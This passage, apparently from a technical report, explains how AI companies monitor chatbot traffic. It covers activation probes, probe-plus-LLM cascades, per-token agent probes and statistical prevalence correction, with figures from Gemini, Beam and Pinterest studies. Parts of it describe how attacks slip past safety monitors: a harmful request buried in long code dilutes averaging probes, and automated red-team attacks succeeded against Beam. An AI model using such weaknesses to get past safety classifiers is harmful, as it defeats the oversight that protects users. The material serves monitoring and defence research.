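Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model and required almost no additional computation.

The savings come with restrictions. An operator who replaces the chatbot can keep the teacher's labels but must run the training texts through the new chatbot and train a new probe, just as when replacing an embedding model. An embedding classifier can stay as it is when the chatbot changes, unless users also change what they ask. Operators who rent a chatbot over the internet usually receive only text, so they can't train a probe.

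Old conversations are also harder to relabel with a probe. Reflection AI's training set has 52,387 conversations and 2.1 billion tokens, and the probe reads 5,120 numbers per token. Storing those numbers at two bytes each would take about 22 terabytes, whereas storing one embedding of 3,072 numbers per conversation would take about 0.6 gigabytes. An operator who relies on probes would therefore normally have to run the chatbot over an old archive again to add a category.

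Anthropic's newer method reuses the chatbot's computation without a separate classifier. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude writes a brief safety assessment. The server still has the processed conversation in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few words. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger LLM classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also be wrong. Self-assessment takes more computation than a probe, but it needs no new classifier when the model changes.

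### Averages and maximums

A conversation of n tokens produces n activations, x₁ to x_n, which the probe has to turn into one score. The mean-pooled linear probe gives every token a score w·x_j and averages them:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

The logistic formula then turns f plus a constant b into a probability p. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage, as it does in an embedding, but the dilution can be greater here because some chatbot inputs are now far longer than an embedding model would accept. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's probes on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code. A 30-token request would be one part in 30,000 of a prompt that long. If b is 0 and the rest of the text scores −4, the request needs an average score of about 120,000 to bring p up to 0.5, compared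 with 4 in a 60-token prompt.

Taking the maximum removes the dilution:

f = max_j w·x_j

If the highest-scoring token in a request scores 4, the conversation now scores at least 4, however long it is. But a single stray token can trigger a false alarm, and a long text has many tokens. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the rest, the probe would flag 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens.

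A compromise is to average the scores within a short window as it slides along the text, then keep the highest average. With a ten-token window, one token that scores 6 among neighbours at −4 gives an average of −3, while a 30-token request that scores 4 throughout gives 4. Kramár and colleagues used this approach for their main probe, with ten tokens per window and learned weights that let some tokens count more than others.

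Averaging works well when the evidence is spread over the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. On six sets of conversations unlike the training data, plain averaging did almost as well as the best methods, which were weighted averages. Taking the maximum did worse on most of the six sets. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its context. An operator therefore has to choose the pooling method to suit the label.

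### Gemini's cyber-misuse probe

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because many legitimate requests look similar, such as asking how a famous breach happened or having code checked for weaknesses. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts and the harmless lookalikes, so the classifiers were measured largely against human judgement. Ordinary user traffic counted as harmless.

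The training set had only about 3,200 examples, none of them long prompts. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also set the thresholds using short prompts. The test data differed from the training data in several ways. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts were all about coding and came from a different Google product, and the long attacks placed a harmful request before, between or after large amounts of code.

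The table gives error rates for three prompted Gemini models and four probes. The last column combines nine tests, including some not shown in the table.

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
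| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Probe, best window (main probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Probe, sum of 20 maximums | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.14% |

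The plain average caught 86% of short attacks but missed almost every long one. The sum of 20 maximums caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The main probe avoided both errors without being trained on long prompts.

Learning the weights from short prompts was not enough for a probe to work reliably on long ones. Suppose a weighted average gives each harmful token r times the weight of an ordinary one. For 30 harmful tokens to receive half the total weight, r must be 99 in a prompt of 3,000 tokens and about 30,000 in a prompt of 900,000. Training on short prompts doesn't teach a probe to separate tokens that sharply. Adding long prompts to the training set reduced the weighted-average probe's misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

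The main probe appears to beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks, but the difference may be only a few prompts. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test of 231 attacks, in which case the probe missed seven and Flash missed 14. Flash did much better on disguised attacks unlike any training example, missing 21% while the probe missed 42%.

Google DeepMind says the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted Gemini classifier. A caption in the paper says that probes also performed better than language models, but the printed results support this only for Flash Lite. Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than the main probe.

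The weighted error itself needs care. Kramár and colleagues state that a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a false alarm on a harmless lookalike 2, and a missed attack 5. The printed totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead. For Flash, the two false-positive rates on ordinary traffic add up to 1.0, the two on lookalikes to 33.8 and the five miss rates to 57.5, which gives

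(50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.8 + 2 × 57.5) / 114 = 2.04

With a weight of 5, Flash's error would be 3.1% and the main probe's 4.2%. Flash has the lower error either way, and the gap widens if misses matter more.

The heavy weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because attacks are rare. If one short prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 12% of the main probe's flags would be correct, so a second classifier would have to recheck them.

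### A cascade with two thresholds

A cascade uses the cheap classifier for clear cases and an expensive one for the rest. With a probe score p and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the rule is:

- if p ≤ τ₁, pass the prompt as harmless;
- if τ₁ < p < τ₂, ask the LLM;
- if p ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt as harmful.

Such a system can be more accurate than either of its parts. Here is an invented test of 1,000 prompts, of which the probe finds 80 uncertain:

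| | Errors on 920 clear cases | Errors on 80 uncertain cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| LLM alone | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Cascade | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The cascade is more accurate than either the probe or the LLM alone because the LLM is better at the uncertain cases and the probe is better at the clear ones. If the LLM had made five errors on the clear cases instead of 22, using it for every case would have been more accurate than the cascade, which would only have saved money.

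For Gemini, error was lowest when the main probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and it was lower than with either Flash or the probe alone. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error again. So the probe seems to have been more accurate than Flash on the prompts that the probe scored as clear-cut, even though it was less accurate overall.

The evidence for this improvement is weak. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the ranking of the methods. The bars also measure different things. The probe's show how much the result might change with another 100 training runs, while Flash's show the effect of a limited number of test prompts. The researchers chose the best point on the curve using test results, which slightly favours the cascade. They consider this acceptable because only one setting varied.

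The savings are clearer than the gain in accuracy, although their size is uncertain. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cut the LLM bill to about a twelfth, and sending roughly 3%, the share given in an appendix, would cut it to about a thirty-third. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would require fewer calls or shorter prompts. An operator would have to measure the share on its own traffic, because the test contained far more attacks than users normally send.

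McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit for high-stakes conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe detected 43% of these conversations and the best LLM detected 55%. They then sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to an LLM and averaged the two scores. This did better than the probe or an LLM alone for the same amount of computation.

Their rule for choosing the uncertain cases would not suit most chat traffic. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the median would fall among ordinary harmless conversations, and the LLM would mostly reread those. Two fixed thresholds avoid this problem.

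Large AI companies already use cascades of this kind. Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have deployed cascades that begin with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic, starting with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

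### When the cheap stage is confidently wrong

A cascade can correct a mistake only if the first classifier is unsure. Let c be the share of harmful prompts that score below τ₁, d the share between the thresholds, and R the LLM's recall on those. The remaining harmful prompts score above τ₂, so

recall of the cascade = (1 − c − d) + d × R ≤ 1 − c

If the first stage confidently passes 60% of attacks, the cascade's recall can't exceed 40%, even with a perfect LLM behind it.

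Majhi and colleagues ran into this problem with their TF-IDF classifiers. They trained boosted trees on attacks from four public collections and tested them on attacks from five others. A list of fixed patterns screened the prompts first. The trees then passed prompts that scored below 0.35, blocked those above 0.65, and sent the rest to Mamba-130M, a small language model fine-tuned for the task.

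The TF-IDF classifier gave what Majhi and colleagues call confident benign predictions to 2,307 (72%) of the 3,196 attacks from unseen sources. TF-IDF has no feature for a word that was absent from the training texts, so the classifier scores an unfamiliar attack only on its familiar words. If those look harmless, the score is low. A low score can therefore mean either that the training texts included many similar, harmless prompts or that they included almost none of the prompt's words.

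Mamba-130M caught only 397 of the 2,307 missed attacks. This raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, compared with 0.981 when Mamba read every prompt. Recall is easier to interpret because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. It was about 28% without Mamba, 40% with the cascade and 97.5% with Mamba alone.

The 72% must include the 397 attacks that Mamba recovered. The trees can't have confidently passed those, because those attacks reached the next stage. The share of attacks that the trees confidently passed is therefore closer to 60%.

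The same type of classifier had an F1 of 0.968 on familiar sources, so a test on those sources would not have revealed the weakness. An operator can look for confident errors by leaving one source out of training and counting how many of its harmful texts score below τ₁. Sending the LLM a random sample of the conversations that the classifier confidently passed would also reveal some errors, though few if harm is rare.

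Lowering τ₁ sends more cases to the LLM. With a narrower band, from 0.45 to 0.55, Majhi and colleagues got an F1 of only 0.478 on the unseen sources. But a wider band can't help much with attacks that score close to zero unless it sends nearly everything to the LLM.

Activation probes should be less vulnerable to new vocabulary, because the chatbot has already learned what the words mean. But they can still give a wrong label with high confidence. When an attack is surrounded by harmless code in a long prompt, averaging gives the prompt almost the same score as the harmless code alone, so a cascade built on the plain-average Gemini probe would rarely send it to the LLM. More training on short prompts would not fix this error, because it comes from the pooling method.

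### Beam: a score for every token

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe also looks for cyber misuse, but in sessions where Beam works as an agent, writing code and running commands over many steps. Alfano and colleagues call a recorded session a trace, and the median trace in the test set has about 19,000 tokens. A user may make a harmful request halfway through, Beam may refuse, and the work may then continue harmlessly, so the operator needs to know where in the trace the harm is.

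Instead of pooling once at the end, the probe keeps a running memory of 128 numbers and updates it after each token:

memory_t = (1 − z_t) × memory_(t−1) + z_t × new_t

Both z_t and new_t depend on the current activation. Each element of z_t lies between 0 and 1, and the probe keeps the old value where that element is close to 0 and replaces it where the element is close to 1. A logistic formula turns the memory into a harm score for the current token. The probe can retain information about a request made thousands of tokens earlier without diluting it by averaging, and its score can fall again after a refusal. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters.

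The training set has about 1.04 million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one on chunk labels and one on a single label per trace. In one pair, chunk labels raised average recall for harmful requests from 32% to 81%, while average recall for harmful traces fell slightly, from 92% to 90%. These averages cover false-positive rates up to 10% and are converted from the scores they reported. A single label per trace is enough to train a probe to recognise harmful traces, but not to find the harmful part.

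The main comparison is with Kimi K3, a much larger LLM that read each chunk with the preceding conversation and gave it a harm score from 0 to 100. The researchers chose thresholds for each classifier so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless traces in the validation set.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks found | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
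| Harmful traces found | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Average recall on chunks, at false-positive rates up to 10% | 78% | 58% |

The probe is 20 points ahead in the first row, but the comparison is not quite fair because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. The last row corrects for that, and the probe is still 20 points ahead.

The difference between the probe and Kimi K3 almost disappears on whole traces. A trace counts as found if the classifier flags any chunk in it, and harmful traces have nearly nine harmful chunks on average, so Kimi K3 can miss several and still find the trace. At this setting, the probe would therefore add little accuracy for an operator who only wants to know which sessions to review. But when the classifiers could flag at most 1% of harmless traces, the probe found 80% of harmful traces and Kimi K3 found 65%.

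The probe's first alert came within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful traces, earlier in 279 and later in 795. The probe never alerted in the other 168. An alert in a later chunk may be too late to prevent the first harmful action.

The source of the training data also mattered. Alfano and colleagues compared a probe trained only on synthetic sessions with one trained on a similar number of chunks from a mixture of synthetic, real and purchased sessions. On real and purchased test sessions, the synthetic-only probe had an average recall of 43% over the same range, compared with 69% for the mixed-data probe. On new synthetic sessions they scored 88% and 87%, so an operator who tested only on synthetic sessions would have missed the first probe's lower recall on the others.

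### The labels behind Beam's 93.1%

An LLM workflow produced all the training and test labels. It split each conversation into chunks and answered a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer was uncertain, it asked more specific questions or followed both possible paths. A chunk received a label only if every path led to the same verdict. Unlabelled chunks provided context during training, but predictions on them were not scored, and the test excluded them.

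Leaving out doubtful cases had little effect on this test, though it usually makes a test easier. Only 99 of about 117,300 test chunks were unlabelled. Even if all 99 were harmful and the probe had missed every one, its recall would fall only from 93.1% to 92.7%. The workflow gave almost every chunk a definite label, including chunks that human experts might have disagreed about.

The more serious problem is that Alfano and colleagues report no systematic human check of the labels. They did inspect some chunks that the probe had flagged in harmful traces but the workflow had labelled harmless, and many of these seemed to contain harm. They left the labels unchanged, so the probe's measured false-positive rate may be too high. This check can't show how often the workflow wrongly labelled a chunk harmful, or how often the workflow and the probe both missed harm.

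The other two studies involved people more. Experts labelled the short Gemini attacks and lookalikes. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their test conversations and discarded the ambiguous ones, which probably made their test easier. They also labelled a subset by hand and found high agreement with GPT-4o.

For Beam, 93.1% is the share of the workflow's "harmful" labels that the probe reproduced, which could differ from the share of actually harmful chunks that it found. The comparison with Kimi K3 favours the probe, which had learned from a million of the workflow's decisions, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt with the policy and examples and made one call per chunk. Alfano and colleagues note that a probe can beat a single-call classifier in this way without being better than the workflow.

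If 15% of the chunks labelled harmful were really harmless, and Kimi K3 correctly passed all of them while the probe flagged them all, Kimi K3's true recall would be 0.727 / 0.85 = 86%, and the probe's would be (0.931 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 92%. The gap would shrink from 20 points to six. The actual error rate is unknown, and the workflow's mistakes could also have lowered the probe's score.

Results were more mixed in tests with labels from other sources. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, the probe found 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 found 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%, recall was 75% for the probe and 77% for Kimi K3, so the probe was no longer ahead. The new labels may not be the only reason, since these were single requests and the probe had trained mostly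 on long sessions.

The probe and Kimi K3 both rarely raised false alarms on real work. Among 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one, although the probe scored every token while Kimi K3 judged most sessions as a whole. The probe also did well on recorded attacks by an automated system from Gray Swan, a security company, whose own judge decided which attacks had succeeded. Of 15,507 attempts, 8.27% had succeeded against Beam, but only 0.56% would have done so without the probe flagging them by the end of Beam's response. The attacking system got no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the system had tried to elicit.

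Security experts could settle how much of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 is real by doing a blind review of a random sample of the chunks where the two classifiers disagree.

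## Estimating how common something is from a classifier that errs

Many monitoring questions are about how often something occurs across all chats, such as what share concern health or whether harmful requests became more common last month. Wrong labels barely affect such an estimate if false alarms and misses are about equal in number. For rare categories they seldom are, because the chats that could be falsely flagged far outnumber the chats that could be missed.

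### A daily estimate at Pinterest

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run for over a year. It labels images and videos rather than chats, but the method carries over. If C is the number of views an item received that day, and Y is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if not, then

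prevalence = Σ C·Y / Σ C

For chats, C would usually be 1.

Tens of millions of items can receive views in a day, so an LLM labels only a sample, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy. A plain random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless content. If one item in 1,000 broke the rule, 10,000 labels would turn up about ten violations, and chance alone could easily make that four or 16. Pinterest therefore uses the risk scores that its enforcement models already produce. It draws items with a chance proportional to

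w = C × (s + ε)

where s is the score and ε is a small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the draw. The score only decides which items the LLM reads.

Such a sample contains far too many violations, so the estimate divides each item by p, its chance of being drawn:

estimate = Σ (C·Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

Suppose a student classifier gives 10,000 of a million chats a high score and the other 990,000 a low one. Annotators read 500 from each group and find 50 harmful chats in the high-scoring group and one in the low-scoring group. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the chats gives an estimate of 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.30%. Dividing 51 by 1,000 would give 5.1%, because high-scoring chats make up half the sample but only 1% of the traffic. The one harmful chat in the low-scoring group represents 1,980 chats, and without it the weighted estimate would be 0.10%.

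Relying too heavily on the score makes this problem worse. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% broke a rule, and drew samples of 10,000. Weighting the sampling by score as well as views narrowed the 95% interval by about 46% compared with views alone, which would otherwise require 3.4 times as many labels. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items dominated the estimate.

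A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers made the simulated score less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while the interval widened by up to 63%. An operator could therefore use a mediocre student model to choose which chats to label.

In production, including the score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by six to 11, depending on the policy. Pinterest can typically detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% of a policy's average level. It keeps the levels confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

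The weighting corrects for how the system draws items, but not for the LLM's labelling errors. If an LLM had labelled the chats in the example and its one positive in the low-scoring group had been wrong, the estimate would have been three times too high.

### False positives swamp a low rate

Let π again be the prevalence, R the classifier's recall and F its false-positive rate. Correct flags make up a share R·π of all chats and false alarms a share F·(1 − π), so

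measured rate = R·π + F·(1 − π)

With a prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the measured rate is 0.0009 + 0.00999 = 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. Improving recall wouldn't help, since perfect recall would raise the measured rate to 1.10%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lower the measured rate to 0.19%, which is still almost double the true rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping recall above a minimum.

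The error runs the other way for common categories. False alarms and misses cancel when F·(1 − π) = (1 − R)·π, that is, when

π = F / (1 − R + F)

The same classifier measures a category's share correctly when the true share is 9.1%. It overstates the share of rarer categories and understates the share of more common ones, so it would put a category that covers 20% of chats at 18.8%.

Measuring F well enough is difficult, even with human reviewers. For one Pinterest policy, a majority vote of three LLM labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's on the company's gold set. The reviewer therefore wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. If a reviewer erred that often on everyday content, nearly all the measured violations of a rarely broken policy would be false. Gold sets often contain many borderline cases, so the everyday rate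 is presumably much lower, but only a test on everyday content can measure it. Pinterest regularly sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers for this purpose.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If R and F are known, the operator can solve the equation for the prevalence:

π = (measured rate − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests. The smallest LLM among the safety filters for ordinary processors had a recall of 0.708 and a false-positive rate of 0.038. If it flagged 4% of an operator's traffic, the corrected prevalence would be

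(0.040 − 0.038) / (0.708 − 0.038) = 0.3%

However, the test used only 600 harmless prompts, so the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.023 to 0.053. The lower figure gives an estimated prevalence of 2.5% and the higher one gives −2.0%. Since a negative share is impossible, the operator has learned only that the prevalence is probably below 2.5%.

Narrowing this to ±0.1 percentage points would take about 310,000 labelled harmless prompts. With a stricter threshold, Chegini and colleagues' classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.1% instead of 5%. This more than halved its recall, but it would also reduce the number of harmless prompts needed for the same margin from about 280,000 to 24,000. The best threshold for estimating a rate can therefore be much stricter than the best one for catching harmful chats.

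The correction also assumes that the classifier errs as often on live traffic as it did in the test. The 600 test prompts included many harmless ones that looked harmful. If the false-positive rate on ordinary chats were a third of the test rate, the same 4% flag rate would imply a prevalence of 3.9% instead of 0.3%.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between LLM and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect.

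### When the classifier flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human review of them confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a measured rate of zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives −F / (R − F), which is zero at best.

In a set of 220 conversations, an LLM judge recorded a suspected bug of this kind in 125, mostly in how the assistant handled order confirmations. The quality check did not use these records. It failed a conversation only when the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so it passed all 220.

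For these defects, the check's recall (R) and false-positive rate (F) were both zero. Whenever R equals F, the measured rate equals F at every prevalence, so no formula can recover the true rate from it. A program generated the test conversations and overrepresented difficult situations, so real orders may go wrong less often. To find out how often they do, the company would need people to read a random sample that includes conversations the check had passed.

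### Adding the average error

Prediction-powered inference uses such a sample to correct the classifier's rate directly:

estimate = average student label over all traffic + average of (gold label − student label) over the sample

Suppose a student flags 4.0% of a million chats. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 41 (4.1%), while annotators find that six (0.6%) are harmful. The student overestimates the rate in the sample by 3.5 percentage points, and subtracting that from 4.0% gives an estimate of 0.5%. This estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the student makes, because a random sample contains those mistakes in the same proportions as the full traffic, give or take chance. The operator doesn't need separate figures for recall and false positives from another test.

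A refinement, PPI++, controls how much the student counts:

estimate = average gold label in the sample + λ × (average student label over all traffic − average student label in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the student's labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be using only yes-or-no labels.

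The table shows 95% margins of error, in percentage points, from applying their formulas to a random sample of 1,000 gold labels and practically unlimited traffic. The common category has a prevalence of 30%, a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 10%. The rare category has a prevalence of 0.3% and the safety filter's error rates.

| Method | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 2.84 | 0.34 |
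| Rogan–Gladen | 2.95 | 1.78 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.23 | 1.20 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2.05 | 0.33 |

For the common category, PPI++ with the student and 1,000 gold labels is as precise as using about 1,900 gold labels alone. For the rare category, the original method is 3.5 times less precise than using the gold labels alone, because the student's many false alarms add noise. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.05, but then the student contributes almost nothing. The rare-category margins are only rough, since 1,000 chats would contain about three harmful ones. Even the best margin is as large as the prevalence.

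A rare category therefore needs both a correction and a sample that favours suspicious chats. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allows this combination. Let g be a model's prediction for a chat, between 0 and 1, let h be the chance that the operator selects the chat for human labelling, and let y be the gold label. The corrected label is

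g + (y − g) / h if a person labelled the chat, and g if not

For a chat with g = 0.02 and h = 0.05, this gives 19.62 if the annotator says yes and −0.38 if the annotator says no. Neither makes sense as a label for one chat. But averaged over the random selection, the corrected label is

h × [g + (y − g) / h] + (1 − h) × g = y

so averages over many chats come out right, even if the model is badly wrong. An accurate model makes y − g small and the average less noisy. The operator can set h high for suspicious chats and low for the rest, but must know it for every chat and never set it to zero. A team that reviews only flagged chats breaks this rule and can learn nothing about what the classifier missed.

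Egami and colleagues fit the prediction model to the gold labels, using the LLM's label and other information about each text, and apply it only to texts it was not trained on. The corrected labels can then replace true labels in a regression, for example to test whether harmful requests depend on the language or the time of day. In one of their simulations, LLM-style labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% intervals from a regression on the uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

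### When the annotators err

These methods treat the human labels as correct, so errors in those labels carry over into the estimate. They matter most when the category is rare. If annotators caught every harmful chat but wrongly marked one harmless chat in 500, a true prevalence of 0.1% would appear as about 0.3%, and prediction-powered inference would reproduce that inflated figure.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated a more common category, with a prevalence of about 43%. Two annotators labelled a tenth of 50,000 items, and an expert settled the labels for between a tenth and a quarter of those. Some items were hard for both annotators, so the two tended to make the same mistakes. The table shows how often 95% intervals for the prevalence contained the true value.

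| Labels treated as correct | Easy case | Realistic case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label of the two annotators | 82% | 57% | 43% |
| Expert's labels only | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Annotators' labels, corrected with the expert's | 95% | 95% | 94% |

The annotators' errors largely cancelled when averaged over 1,000 simulations. In the realistic case, the average estimate was only 0.1 percentage points too high. Individual estimates varied much more than their intervals indicated, probably because each simulated pair of annotators tended to err in one direction. An operator normally has only one team of annotators, so it can't count on another team's errors to cancel theirs.

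The method in the last row applies the same kind of correction twice. The expert's labels are used to correct the annotators' labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct the classifier's. The expert should see most of the disagreements but also a random share of the cases where the annotators agreed, since two people can make the same mistake. In the realistic case, the valid intervals were about 2.5 times as wide as the misleading ones. The method assumes the expert is right, so any bias the expert has carries over into the estimate.

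The annotators' errors biased a regression much more. Chew and Williams estimated how the category depended on another variable, with a true slope of 1. Uncorrected methods gave estimates that were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true slope, even when they used the two annotators' majority label.

### When errors cancel

Averages can be accurate even when individual predictions are poor. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained small models to predict the quality of a chatbot's answers from its uncertainty about each token, rather than from text or embeddings. They calculated this uncertainty from the probabilities of the chatbot's 20 most likely choices.

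On maths and science questions, the models accurately estimated a chatbot's overall accuracy on a benchmark even when they could barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If the errors on single answers are independent and typically about 30 points, the average over 900 answers is off by about 30 / √900 = 1 point.

The researchers then tried to predict an LLM judge's average scores for 11 categories of real user prompts, leaving each category out of training in turn. For four of nine chatbots, the predicted averages correlated closely with the judge's (0.79 to 0.91). For the other five, the correlation was not significant. Averaging removes independent errors, but not an error shared by a whole category. If every prediction for creative writing is five points too high, the average will be five points too high, however many answers it includes.

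Eleven categories are also too few to measure a correlation precisely. The 95% interval for the lowest of the four successful correlations ran from 0.37 to 0.94. A high correlation means the models ranked the categories much as the judge did. This is useful for deciding where to look first, but it is weak evidence of how good the answers were.

### False trends and false differences

If a classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate in two groups of chats, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

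difference in measured rates = (R − F) × difference in prevalence

The errors shrink the difference but preserve its direction, as long as R is greater than F. The same holds when comparing two months of traffic. With a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, a doubling of harmful chats from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the measured rate from 1.09% to 1.18%. The measured increase of 0.09 percentage points is close to the true increase of 0.1, but it represents growth of 8% instead of 100%.

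If a classifier's error rates differ between two languages, the measured rates of harm can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose 0.1% of chats in both English and Portuguese are harmful, but the false-positive rate is 1% in English and 2% in Portuguese. The measured rates would be 1.09% and 2.09%, so harmful chats would appear almost twice as common in Portuguese.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) documents such an effect in 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. Given the same question as the crowdworkers, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of harmless comments without the word "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowdworker flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

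People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other. As a result, Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowdworkers' majority labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. Replacing "you" with words like "they" in a sample of the threads removed two-thirds of the distortion, so the word itself caused much of it.

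Correcting for overall error rates made the false trend larger. The correction divides the measured trend by the gap between the classifier's recall and its false-positive rate. Haiku's gap was about 0.46, so the trend rose from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. Dividing by the gap reverses the shrinking caused by evenly spread errors, but it also magnifies the effect of errors that vary with the structure of the conversation.

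Agreement with human labels didn't reveal the problem either. When both LLMs flagged as many comments as the crowdworkers did, Haiku had a higher kappa than Google's Gemma 3 (0.31 against 0.26). Yet toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell in both Gemma's and the crowdworkers'. Yue and Vance also compared news sites by their share of toxic comments. Haiku's labels reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of sites that the human labels clearly ranked.

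The "you" bias was much weaker in a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns also address the other party. Haiku's errors still made the trend there look weaker than it was. The share of unsafe turns rose by 1.02 points per turn according to human labels, but by 0.52 according to Haiku's.

An operator can look for false differences between languages, topics or months by comparing how often the classifier flags chats from each that people have judged harmless. If the rates differ, each group needs a correction based on its own gold labels. Changes over time need an extra check because a new version of the LLM can suddenly shift every label. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, it relabels the same items and has experts review the positives that carry the most weight before treating the rise as real.

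Confirming a small difference takes many human labels. Yue and Vance designed a sampling method that favours comments which strongly affect the trend and whose labels are hard to predict. In simulations, 1,000 human labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowdworkers' slight fall from no change.
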